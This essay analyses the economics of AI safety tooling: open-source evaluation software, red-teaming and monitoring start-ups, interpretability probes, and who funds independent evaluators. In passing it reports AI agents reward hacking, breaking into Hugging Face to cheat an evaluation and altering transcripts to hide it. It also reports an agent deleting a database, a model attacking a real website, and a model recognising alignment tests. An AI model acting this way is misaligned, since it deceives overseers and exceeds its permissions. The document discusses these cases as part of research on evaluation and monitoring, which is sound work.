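*Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, examines why programmers and companies contribute to open-source software. Programmers enjoy their peers' recognition and gain a reputation that can lead to better jobs or investors' money. A company may release code because it sells a complement, a product that people want more when the code is cheap and common. Lerner and Tirole compared this to giving away the razor to sell more blades, and expected it mainly from companies that could not have earned much from the code itself.

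Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a simpler motive. It needed software for its own evaluations and wanted other people to test models well. In May 2024 it released Inspect, which lets researchers set up multi-step tests, score the results and keep detailed records of what the model did. More than 240 people have contributed to the code. AISI has since published a guide to the surrounding infrastructure, such as secure places to run untrusted code and ways to control spending on models, because every team that attempted serious evaluation had been building it from scratch.

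Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes how a free tool replaced the company's own testing framework, on which it had run tens of thousands of test samples. Apollo expected the switch to take weeks of work, slow the arrival of new features and give it less say over the design. It switched anyway after a three-month trial, because it expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken its own staff months to build, and because converting its tests for partners who used other software had been painful. The switch ended an in-house project that Apollo had paid for, which is the saving that supporters of open release hope for, and no seller lost a customer.

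JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, later founded Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit whose tools include Inspect. METR has built its own platform on top of Inspect for larger evaluations and released that as open source too.

Of the labs, Anthropic has come closest to giving a safety tool away completely. It released Petri in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model, the auditor, invents situations and tries them on the model under test. Another model reads the transcripts and scores them for deception, flattery or willingness to help with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

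In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. The third version, released at the same time, can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use, which makes it harder for the model to recognise a test.

Lerner and Tirole's account fits Petri well. Anthropic sells access to models and needed the tool anyway, so it gave up little revenue by open-sourcing it. If other developers adopt Petri, Anthropic can compare Claude with their models on a test it helped design. But a start-up planning to sell automated alignment tests now has to offer something better than a free tool that a leading lab uses on its own models.

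Docent, a tool from the non-profit Transluce, has a less settled source of income. It summarises, groups and searches the long records that AI agents produce. More than 25 organisations have used it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and the investment firm Bridgewater, according to Transluce's appeal to donors. It was also part of the safety analysis of Claude 4 before release. Transluce was seeking $11 million for the year, and sales supplied only about 20% of its funding. It wanted donations to support it while it turned those sales into a sustainable business.

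That plan faces competition from a free public-sector tool. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains how to use AISI's open-source tool to find out why an agent failed or succeeded, which is much of what Docent does. A free tool can therefore take customers from a non-profit trying to support itself through sales, as well as from start-ups.

Interpretability has had free software for longer. Neel Nanda wrote the first version of TransformerLens in 2022, and researchers use it to record and change the internal activity of models whose weights anyone can download. Northeastern University's nnsight does a similar job and can also run experiments on large models hosted elsewhere. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation granted $9 million to the computing service behind it. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme wrote circuit-tracer, which traces some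 of the steps between a model's input and its answer, and Anthropic released it in 2025. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing what researchers have found inside models, became open source the same year. Most of this work has relied on volunteers, universities and grants.

Investors put about $207 million into Goodfire even though these open-source libraries were available. The libraries mostly serve academic and independent researchers, and a lab that wants to use them on its largest models has to adapt them to its own systems. A company that sells interpretability also sells the judgement of people who know which experiments to run, which is much harder to get from an open-source library.

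### Tests that lose their value in public

Publishing a test, unlike copying a program, can make it less useful, because the test can end up in a model's training data even if nobody intended to cheat. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe this contamination as a persistent problem. They maintained Inspect Evals, a free collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. They found it hard to get results on private tests because each owner restricts access differently, so they proposed a trusted central system that could run those tests without exposing the questions.

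Vals AI has built its business around this difference between software and questions. It gives away software, including Valkyrie, which runs agent tests across many machines, and a library that lets programmers call different developers' models in the same way. A competitor that copies both still cannot produce a Vals score without the secret questions.

Vals raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation in August 2026 (Krishnan, 2026, *Series A*). Its revenue had grown to eight times the total for 2025, while its number of customers had doubled. If both figures cover the same period, the average customer was paying about four times as much. But Vals has not published its revenue in dollars, and growing eightfold is easier from a small start. It released a cybersecurity benchmark along with the announcement, so it may try the same approach with tests for dangerous abilities.

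Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. When Abbas and her co-authors added a published test to their collection, they ran it on leading models and checked whether the scores came within 5% of the original results. Larger differences were fairly common, often because the test's creators had not published their exact settings, and some of the original code had bugs. Outsiders can't run this check on a private test, so a lab that gets a surprisingly bad score has to trust the seller or argue with it. A seller could let outsiders judge its standards by publishing old questions once it has replaced them, and it would lose little by doing so.

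### Earning money from free software

The simplest way to make money from open software is to run it for customers. Langfuse, whose software records and evaluates what AI applications do, lets anyone run the core product for free and without limits. It makes money from a hosted version and doesn't sell support to people who run the free version themselves. Transluce also focuses on hosting. It doesn't generally support customers who want to run Docent on their own computers, but it will arrange this for companies with sensitive data.

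Frontier labs are unlikely to pay for a hosted version of a safety tool, because their engineers can run the free version and they don't want to upload records of unreleased models to another company's servers. The organizations that need the tool most may therefore be the most likely to use it without paying.

Open-core companies give away the basic software and charge for features that large organisations need. Langfuse's *Pricing* lists audit logs, rules for how long to keep data and finer control over who can see what. A bank's compliance department may insist on these features, though few individual programmers would miss them. If five labs were the only customers, the extras would have to be worth more than $2.5 million a year to each lab to cover the costs in the base example. The model makes more sense with hundreds of business customers.

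A supplier can also sell its staff's time. Transluce, for example, works as a contractor for the European Union's AI Office. This pays for the hours worked, but it repays the cost of development only if the supplier charges well above what those hours cost.

Promptfoo combined most of these methods before the company was sold. Ian Webster was leading a team building AI features at Discord, the chat service, when he found that existing security software could not test them properly. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that he wrote his own tool on nights and weekends and released it for free. In 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo turned it into a company. They raised $5 million that year and $18.4 million in July 2025. RTTNews (2026) puts the company's value at the time of the second round at about $85.5 million.

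The free version included every evaluation feature and up to 10,000 red-teaming probes (requests to the system under test) a month, according to Sacra. Companies paid for more probes and for shared dashboards, compliance reports, support and the option to run the platform on their own servers. Charging by the probe made sense because generating attacks and grading the answers uses computing power, so heavy users cost more to serve. The free version also brought in customers who had already tried the product, which saved money on sales.

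Webster and D'Angelo reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo by the time of the sale, and 130,000 were active each month. Teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies relied on it, though many of them may have paid nothing. In mid-2025, just over 30 of those companies were running the paid platform. If Promptfoo's 23 employees each cost $250,000 a year, 30 customers would each have to pay about $190,000 a year to cover that cost. Large companies could plausibly pay that much for a red-teaming product, but Promptfoo has not published its revenue.

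On 9 March OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo. It planned to put the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, and to keep developing the open-source version. The price is undisclosed. If OpenAI paid the 2025 valuation, it spent 3.7 times the $23.4 million that investors had put in. So the investors may well have made a good return, whether or not customers ever covered Promptfoo's costs.

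According to its code repository, Promptfoo is part of OpenAI but has so far remained under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code for free, even commercially. In June, OpenAI began winding down Evals, its own product for testing AI applications, and told users to move to Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI earns far more from models and agents than it could from testing software, so it benefits if free tests make businesses more willing to use its models and agents.

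Promptfoo's independence is harder to preserve. Its website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users, and Sacra expects some companies that use several developers' models to prefer a supplier without ties to one of them. The licence also lets these companies copy the code and continue the project without OpenAI, but somebody would have to pay to develop new attacks as models and defences change.

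### Upkeep and private investment

Inspect Evals shows how hard it can be to find money for maintenance even when a free tool is popular. AISI, METR and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation all used it. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, the non-profit that maintained it, asked AISI for enough money to expand its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to three. Budget limits and a new tax requirement left it with the equivalent of 1.2. It expected to have about two thirds of the engineering hours needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions on time.

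Arcadia asked donors for $50,000 to get through the next three months, and several contributed. Nanda gave $20,000 and Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000 from money they distribute for other donors. Both thought a larger funder should take over. With the extra money, the budget came to £90,000 for the three months, or just under $500,000 a year. Five labs could have covered that for less than $100,000 each. Governments and non-profits used the collection more visibly than labs did, so the labs may not have thought they should pay for it, but AISI and its American counterpart did not cover the cost either.

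The collection has since grown from about 90 tests to more than 200 and has a new maintainer, the London non-profit Generality Labs. According to AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, the maintainers accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance. Other users can report problems and send records that demonstrate them. Arcadia had found that more volunteer contributors meant more review work for its staff. So volunteers reduce the cost of writing new tests more than the cost of keeping old ones working.

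Individual programmers face the same uncertainty. One full-time contributor to Inspect wrote code that Meridian Labs used as the basis for two of its packages. He asked for another $10,000 on Manifund, a website for funding projects, to cover the next month while he looked for long-term support.

Public money may not last either. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) warns that political support for maintaining Britain's AI safety institutions has weakened. If AISI stopped paying for open tools, the code would remain available, but tests would gradually stop working as the software they depend on changed. Arcadia reported that an update to one widely used library had already broken some evaluations completely.

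Free tools save duplicate work, though less than they could. Users told Arcadia that they didn't fully trust some of the tests and ran their own checks, so several organisations were looking for the same mistakes. Abbas and her co-authors also found organisations paying separately to reproduce results that others already had, and proposed a shared database of trusted results. Founders Pledge funded a step in that direction with a grant of only $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition to build a public dashboard. The coalition is a group of researchers that had developed a common format for evaluation results.

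Open code makes errors easier to find, but it also spreads them. If a popular collection contains a faulty test, everyone who runs that test gets the same wrong answer, and agreement between evaluators becomes weaker evidence that they are right. Abbas and her co-authors list this among the risks of their own project. Two evaluators that build their tests separately must each pay for development, but they are less likely to make the same mistake.

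Evidence that free tools have discouraged private investment is limited, partly because nobody can count the start-ups that were never founded. Sellers of evaluation software had modest sales in late 2024, which could reflect competition from free tools, but many companies had barely begun to test their AI applications by then. Investors have since backed Vals, Promptfoo and Goodfire, all of which had free competitors or gave away software themselves. Each had something else to sell, such as private questions, features for large companies or scarce expertise. A start-up whose only product is a program for running tests would have a much harder time, since labs can already get Inspect for free.

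## Selling the same tools to companies that use AI

If companies that use AI buy the same tool as the labs, the labs no longer have to cover its whole cost. In the bargaining example, a supplier that settled separately with five labs received $2 million a year from each, which left it $2.67 million short of the $12.67 million it needed.

Suppose 300 ordinary companies also buy the tool, at $30,000 a year each. They bring in $9 million, and finding and supporting them costs $5 million, so $4 million is left for development and upkeep. The five labs then have to cover only $8.67 million, or $1.73 million each instead of $2.53 million. The seller can still get $2 million from each lab, so it ends the year with $1.33 million more than it needs.

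If sales and support cost the same for every company, about $16,700 a year, the price the seller needs from each lab falls as follows:

| Companies paying $30,000 a year | Left after sales and support | Price needed from each of 5 labs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $2.53 million |
| 100 | $1.33 million | $2.27 million |
| 200 | $2.67 million | $2 million |
| 300 | $4 million | $1.73 million |
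| 600 | $8 million | $0.93 million |
| 950 | $12.67 million | Nothing |

With 200 ordinary companies as customers, the seller would stop losing money, and with 950 it wouldn't need the labs. But if those companies' needs differ from the labs' enough to require a separate version that costs another $2 million a year to maintain, 300 of them would reduce each lab's share only to $2.13 million, and the seller would lose money again.

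### Hobbhahn's case for AGI safety products

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that some tools serve both frontier developers and companies that use AI. He published the essay as Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so he was also defending his own company's decision. By AGI he means systems that could competently run research projects a human expert would need six months or more to complete. He is less sure that the argument holds for AI far beyond that level.

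He starts from the idea that today's failures are small versions of later ones. He expects AGI to come from roughly today's methods, in which developers train a large model on huge amounts of data and then reward it for completing longer and longer tasks. Since late 2024, researchers have seen what he calls "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted, such as scheming. Ordinary users have seen some too. His example is an AI agent that deleted a database at Replit, a coding service.

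If these failures keep their general form as models improve, a tool that companies buy now will still be useful later. Hobbhahn says that his argument depends heavily on this assumption, and that anyone who thinks safety requires a theoretical breakthrough should reject his conclusion. Some tools depend on the assumption less than others. He expects agents to keep using code and English to interact with other software for some time, even if people can no longer read their private reasoning. A monitor that watches actions should therefore stay useful longer than one that reads the reasoning.

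An incident in July 2026 supports the resemblance but also shows its limits. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to work out how to cheat on an evaluation. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, is common in the agents that businesses use. But these models also tried to alter their transcripts to hide what they had done. Apollo's monitor, Watcher, did well on planted failures, but that doesn't show that it would catch a model trying to evade it.

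Hobbhahn then argues that business problems and frontier problems overlap, though he concedes that they are largely separate. Labs want to know whether an agent they use internally is scheming, while most companies want agents that don't leak private information or fall for jailbreaks. Sometimes the two kinds of problem overlap because they need the same method. Once a monitoring system gives reliable warnings about one kind of failure, its makers can adapt it to others. In other cases the same solution works for both. Access controls that keep a dishonest employee away from sensitive files can also keep out a misaligned model.

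Common problems also give the seller more failures to learn from. A monitor that hundreds of companies use will come across many more real failures than a research team looking only for scheming, but the seller learns from them only if customers share the details. One reader of the essay, who was considering building monitors, noted that the most useful examples may contain a customer's private code. If the customer refuses to share them, the seller still gets paid, but its product for the labs doesn't improve.

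Hobbhahn's estimate of the market's size is the least certain part of the argument. Companies spend about 5–10% of their IT budgets on security, and he thinks they could plausibly spend a similar share of their AI budgets on safety. In a shorter version of *The case for AGI safety products*, he writes that the possible market becomes "some meaningful percentage of the entire economy" as AI takes over more of the economy's work.

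OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by September 2026 and Anthropic's had reportedly passed $65 billion, according to *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026). A share of 5% to 10% of this combined $105 billion in spending would be worth roughly $5.3 billion to $10.5 billion a year. The tool in the base example would need at most 0.25% of that share.

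The comparison with IT security may be too generous. Hobbhahn says the share could be much lower if alignment is technically easy, or much higher if safety becomes the only thing holding back very capable AI. Companies also buy security mainly to prevent their own losses. A bank pays heavily when an agent leaks its customers' records, but it would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster that affected everyone, so it has less reason to pay for protection against one.

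Some of the money may also go to the labs. Dotan and colleagues spoke to founders who saw the 2026 uproar over AI safety as a cybersecurity problem, and they expect cyber-defence to become a major business for OpenAI and Anthropic. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the infrastructure company Modal, told them that frontier models were already doing some of the work of Modal's expensive outside security consultants. A start-up selling protection for AI may therefore compete with the companies whose models it protects against for the same budget.

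### Reliability, profit and staff

Even a profitable product can fail to make frontier AI safer. Hobbhahn calls one way this happens "getting pulled sideways". A company might start by selling safety evaluations to labs, which then ask for capability tests and training environments because they value those more. Another might build a safety monitor and find that customers will pay more to learn how well their agents perform. A third might decide that the labs are too small a market and make products that serve ordinary businesses but have no use at the frontier. Hobbhahn had imagined a company much like the third in his reply to Eric's list of business ideas, before he started selling a product himself.

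The temptation is real, since labs ask for far more training environments than benchmarks. Hobbhahn proposes that people who care about extreme risks found the companies and resist the pressure, but he worries about motivated reasoning, including his own. Founders can defend almost any profitable change of direction by saying it will pay for a larger safety team, or that building monitors for ordinary bugs will teach the company to build better monitors in general. He thinks such claims are sometimes true, but that it is very hard to tell when. One rough check for outsiders is whether labs still use the product after several years of changes made for other customers.

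One commenter on the essay was less worried about drifting away from safety. The commenter argued that many successful start-ups change direction at least once, so a founder could build whatever sells and return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. This plan gives up the link between the product and safety that Hobbhahn's case depends on. It also works only if the investors and staff who joined for the profitable product agree to switch back.

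A second objection is that monitors make AI easier to sell. The reader who was considering building them asked whether companies would use less AI if nobody made it reliable enough. He suggested asking whether the capabilities team of a lab that cared only about profit could have built the same product. Hobbhahn replied that good monitors probably would make AI more useful in ordinary applications, but were unlikely to advance the frontier. Labs already have hundreds of people working on that full time, and he saw very little harm in other companies writing code faster. The reader was not fully persuaded, because more commercial use would make developing foundation models more profitable.

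The effect of a single supplier is small. If each of the 300 companies in the example felt safe enough to spend another $100,000 a year on agents, the labs would receive $30 million, or about 0.03% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The objection is stronger if monitoring comes to be what lets whole industries give sensitive work to agents. Another commenter welcomed that possibility, since companies have more reason to invest in alignment if it makes AI more valuable.

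Building products also takes up the time of people who could be working on harder problems. Hobbhahn thinks that theoretical research and most AI governance work should stay in non-profits, because the market would push them towards something easier to sell. He writes that when too little of what a company learns applies to future systems, "going the extra step to productize is more distracting than helpful".

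He accepts the drawbacks elsewhere for two reasons. He expected that by 2026 or 2027 an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for automated safety research, and he guessed that investors would provide the money faster than donors. He also doubts that purely commercial firms would build the right tools in time, because they respond to demand and some risks need action before anything has gone wrong.

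Apollo has kept doing frontier research alongside Watcher. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under an agreement OpenAI signed in November. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. That amounts to two person-years of the kind of research that critics feared a product would displace, though Apollo might have done more of it without a product to sell.

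### What companies have paid for

Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most promising kind of product, but admitted that nobody had yet verified this in practice. The sales figures available when he wrote were not encouraging. In December 2024, Weave, the evaluation product from Weights & Biases, was bringing in only about $1 million a year, or what 33 of the $30,000 customers in the example would pay. It had been on sale for less than a year, but The Information found that corporate customers had been slow to buy from other evaluation start-ups too. A few months later, the cloud-computing company CoreWeave agreed to pay more than $1 billion for Weights & Biases, a price that Weave's sales could hardly have justified.

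Alice offers the best evidence that demand has grown since then. Alice (2026) reports that its AI business grew by more than 500% in two years, to over six times its earlier size. The whole company's recurring revenue is approaching $100 million a year, so the AI business must have earned less than $17 million a year at the start of that period. It probably earned much less, because Alice still sells its older service to online platforms. Alice's *The "Secret Sauce" Protecting the Internet is Now Securing AI* (2026) names TikTok and Amazon among the company's clients.

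Alice is also a close match for the company in the base example, since it uses the same archive of harmful material to serve both labs and other businesses. It tests models for labs, and it lets other businesses set their own rules for a model in use, simulate attacks and check the model's inputs and outputs. More than 150 researchers work in its AI security lab, and Alice counts eight of the ten leading model developers as customers.

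Alice's revenue doesn't show whether any of this is profitable. The company has about 400 employees and sells the time of researchers and engineers as well as software, according to a Hebrew article in Globes, *אחרי המהפך ושינוי השם, הסטארט-אפ שמגייס 140 מיליון דולר*. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, staff alone would cost $80 million of that revenue. Alice may be covering its costs or using investors' money to grow.

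Those investors provided the $140 million that Alice raised in August 2026 and have now invested $280 million altogether. Alice's announcement gave no valuation, and press reports ranged from $700 million to nearly $1 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*.

Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, raised $40 million in May 2026. The company reported more than 20 customers among labs and other large companies, and said that 11 recent system cards had cited its work, but it did not disclose its revenue (Gray Swan, 2026). Twenty customers would each have to pay about $633,000 a year to cover the costs in the base example. A lab might well pay that much, but the figure is 21 times what an ordinary company pays in the example.

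More than 15,000 people compete to break AI models on Gray Swan's Arena, which is unrelated to the model-ranking company of the same name. They have produced over a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train its other two products. Shade attacks a customer's models automatically, and Cygnal monitors models in use and blocks dangerous behaviour. An attack that someone discovers on a lab's new model can therefore improve the protection that Gray Swan sells to a bank.

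Gray Swan has also found a cheaper way to reach customers. Its protection now works inside the AI products of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data, and Snowflake's investment arm joined the funding round. A partner with thousands of customers can save a start-up much of the cost of finding them. If such a deal cut sales and support costs in the example from $5 million to $3 million, the price needed from each lab would fall from $1.73 million to $1.33 million, although the partner would presumably want some of that saving.

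Apollo has not published sales figures for Watcher, but its running costs give an idea of what customers might pay. For a company that spends $1 million a year on coding agents, the extra 3–5% is $30,000–$50,000 a year, about as much as an ordinary company pays for the tool in the example. Much of that presumably pays for the language models that review the agent's actions. Apollo has to earn its own income on top of that, so customers may find the total expensive even if they like the product.

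Free competitors have also appeared. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026) describes a program from the start-up Asymptote Labs that records the commands, file changes and outside tools used by agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Anyone can run it for free on their own machines without opening an account. Asymptote plans to add rules for spotting suspicious activity and controls that stop it in real time, which would bring its offering much closer to Apollo's.

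Asymptote's chief executive, Justin D'Souza, told Help Net Security that some of the first companies to work with Beacon already used security software from CrowdStrike. He thinks such software misses what an agent is trying to do and how its actions fit into the user's task. This suggests that companies with large security budgets still see a need for agent monitoring, though these early design partners may not be paying customers. If a free program records what agents do, Apollo has to charge for judging which actions are dangerous. That judgment is also harder to copy than the recording, since D'Souza considers a common standard for detection rules an unsolved problem.

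Large security companies have been buying start-ups in this field. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera and F5 bought CalypsoAI. All four start-ups tested or protected the AI applications that businesses build and use. The security company SentinelOne invested in Alice in August 2026, although Dina points out that it sells to the same buyers.

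These buyers' salespeople already deal with thousands of corporate security departments, so selling an extra product costs them much less than it would cost a start-up. Their purchases are good evidence that they expect customers to pay for protection against leaks, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The purchases are little evidence of demand for tests of whether a model schemes or would help someone make biological weapons, and none of the four start-ups was known for such tests.

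### Which tools transfer

Red teaming transfers best from labs to companies that use AI, because the same hidden instruction in an email can mislead both a lab's new model and an insurance company's assistant. A supplier can therefore use one collection of attacks for both customers. They need different advice afterwards, since a lab can retrain the model, while the insurance company can only change the assistant's instructions, restrict its access or filter what it reads.

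Agent monitoring could also sell to both labs and their customers, who often run the same coding agents and want to stop them from deleting data or exposing passwords. The two groups may need different products as labs worry more about unreleased models that deliberately avoid detection. A monitor that satisfies a bank might then be too weak for a lab, and the seller would have to spend more on features that only five customers want.

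Companies that use AI can run the same general evaluation software as labs, but it is harder to make money from. A bank can use a lab's program to run tests and record the results, but it needs questions about its own products and rules. Writing those questions is a separate job for each customer, and the program competes with Inspect, which is free. Vals AI avoids some of this difficulty by selling private tests of legal and financial work, because many companies can use the same tests.

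Interpretability tools face a different obstacle, because a company that rents a closed model can't access the internals that a probe reads. The developer can build probes, as Google did in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which focuses on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones, since security defenders ask very similar questions and programmers ask somewhat similar ones. Businesses that use Gemini may benefit from such probes, but a start-up could sell them only to Google.

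Goodfire has found a partial way round this. The Japanese online retailer Rakuten wanted to remove personal information from messages before its AI agent processed them. The filter had to be cheap enough to run on every message and miss almost no personal information, and Rakuten did not want to train it on real customers' data. Goodfire trained several kinds of probe on invented messages, using a small separate model that reads the same text as the agent. This method does not require access to the inside of the agent's own model. But the small model can reveal only what a message contains, so the method is of little use for detecting whether the agent is planning to deceive someone.

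Open-weight models, which anyone can download, remove the obstacle. Goodfire tested three of the most capable, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. To find an internal sign of the behaviour, its researchers compared the average internal activity in two groups of simple, invented code examples and took the difference as a signal of cheating. They then checked what the signal meant by searching ordinary internet text for the passages that triggered it most strongly. One described computer makers who design machines to do well in speed tests rather than in normal use.

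Probes built to detect this signal caught cases that another language model missed when reading the agent's written reasoning. Goodfire also found that the probes worked well on data outside their training set. These results come from a company that sells interpretability. The hacking rates may also overstate what a typical business would see, because models often cheated by recognising that they were in a test or by copying a solution from memory, and everyday work offers fewer chances to do either.

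Cost is a stronger selling point. A probe reuses calculations that the model makes anyway, whereas a second language model has to process all the text again. Goodfire's example is an Anthropic investigation of 481 million transcripts. If each transcript contained 2,000 tokens and a second model cost $1 per million tokens, processing them all once would cost about $960,000. Some transcripts run to millions of tokens, so the real bill could be many times higher. The second model's cost also limits the price of a probe, because a customer won't pay more for a probe than for a second model that does the job equally well.

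Businesses can now get open models through suppliers they already use. In November 2026, Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, began offering several through Microsoft's Foundry service, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. Customers can pay under their existing Microsoft contracts. A host like Baseten has the weights and could run a probe alongside the model for any customer who wanted one. Baseten says it stores no prompts or responses on this service. A probe would suit that policy because it can check the model's activity while the model is running.

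If Goodfire sold through hosts, it would not have to find hundreds of small customers. But a few large hosts could bargain over the price, much as a few labs do. The hosts would have less reason than labs to fear showing Goodfire the weights, because anyone can download them.

These sales help the labs only if what Goodfire learns from them also applies to the labs' models. Goodfire has to retrain its probes for each new model, but a better way of finding a signal of cheating in Kimi K3 might also work on a closed model. Goodfire's other customers contribute less to this knowledge. *Customer Stories* lists two main uses for Goodfire's platform, designing models and making scientific discoveries. A company studying DNA can help pay for the platform without teaching Goodfire much about deception in language models.

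Tests for extreme risks are the hardest tools to sell to companies that use AI, even though an outsider can run many of them without seeing inside the model. A bank has no reason to buy a test of whether a model could help someone make a virus, since it could not retrain the model if the answer was yes. Tests of hacking ability are a partial exception, because they can also show a company what attackers might do to its network. For the other extreme-risk tests, the presence of 300 or even 3,000 ordinary companies does not change the price each lab has to pay, so any help with the cost has to come from governments, donors or perhaps insurers.

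## Who pays independent evaluators

Tests for extreme risks have few buyers outside the labs, and selling them to labs creates a conflict of interest. Users, investors and governments want an outside evaluator's report because they can't take a lab's word that its model is safe. The report is worth more to them the less the evaluator depends on the lab. But they rarely pay for it, since anyone can read a published report for free. The natural customer is the lab, which needs the report to persuade others that its model is safe.

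An evaluator paid by the labs it evaluates can lose money by publishing a damning report, even if no lab threatens it. Suppose an evaluator charges five labs $2 million a year each and spends $9 million a year, leaving a profit of $1 million. If a damning report creates a 30% chance of losing one lab's business for three years, the report costs the evaluator $1.8 million on average, almost two years' profit.

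Concern for its reputation can discourage an evaluator from favoring the client that pays it. The economist Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that an auditor with many clients has little reason to be lenient with one of them, because it could lose the others if they found out. An accounting firm with 500 equal-sized clients would risk losing 499 to please one, while an evaluator with five labs would risk only four, and those four may not mind a lenient evaluator. Having few buyers therefore weakens the evaluator's independence as well as its bargaining position.

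### Credit ratings and financial audits

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but in 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the years between to compare the two systems. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose to about the same level.

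The problem was much worse for securities made from bundles of mortgages, because a small number of investment banks brought the agencies most of that business. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

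After the crisis, new American rules separated the agencies' sales staff from their analysts. The rules also made issuers of such securities share their data with rival agencies, which could then publish unsolicited ratings. Rivals seldom did, since nobody would pay them for the work. The Senate backed a plan for a public board to choose the agency for each new security, but it never took effect, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

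In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it was strict. Enron collapsed the following year. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and had independent directors, instead of managers, choose the auditor. It also created a board to inspect auditors and required listed companies to fund it jointly.

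Companies still pay their own auditors, and auditors still miss frauds. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. But auditing probably depends less on the auditor's integrity than it did in Enron's time.

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how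 much of the improvement came from the central fund alone.

Inspecting evaluators would also help catch honest mistakes. On 29 July 2026, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its cybersecurity tests had gone wrong. According to OpenAI, Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, which a model then attacked.

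### Fees from developers

In November 2025 OpenAI published the terms on which it works with outside testers. It offers all of them money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline compensation on principle. Payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but OpenAI still decides whether to hire the same testers again.

All testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's approval to publish, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the contract extracts OpenAI released, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the work testers produce for OpenAI and the terms of the contract itself. Testers may use their findings for research and education if OpenAI approves the text, but not commercially.

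These terms make it harder for evaluators to recover their costs. An evaluator can't also sell its findings about a new model to an insurer or a bank, so OpenAI's fee has to cover the cost of producing them. Because contract terms are secret, evaluators also can't find out what OpenAI pays their competitors.

OpenAI also advises evaluators on method. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), it asks them to run at least one test of a model's abilities through Codex, its coding agent, because a simpler setup may make the model look weaker than it is. The advice is sensible, and it goes against any interest OpenAI may have in making its models look harmless.

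The playbook's examples also show how much a result can depend on the evaluator's judgement. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at first seemed able to complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found the model had cheated on some of them, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it believed a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. An evaluator could honestly open its report with either finding, and might choose the more reassuring one if it hoped for another contract.

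### Donations

METR has avoided this conflict by taking no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to their models. It relies on donations. One of its largest grants, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together wealthy donors. If one evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, that grant would pay for about 34 years of one person's work.

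Transluce could lose customers for its Docent software if it criticises labs that use it. Sales provide about a fifth of its funding, so a much smaller share of its income is at risk than for an evaluator that relies entirely on sales.

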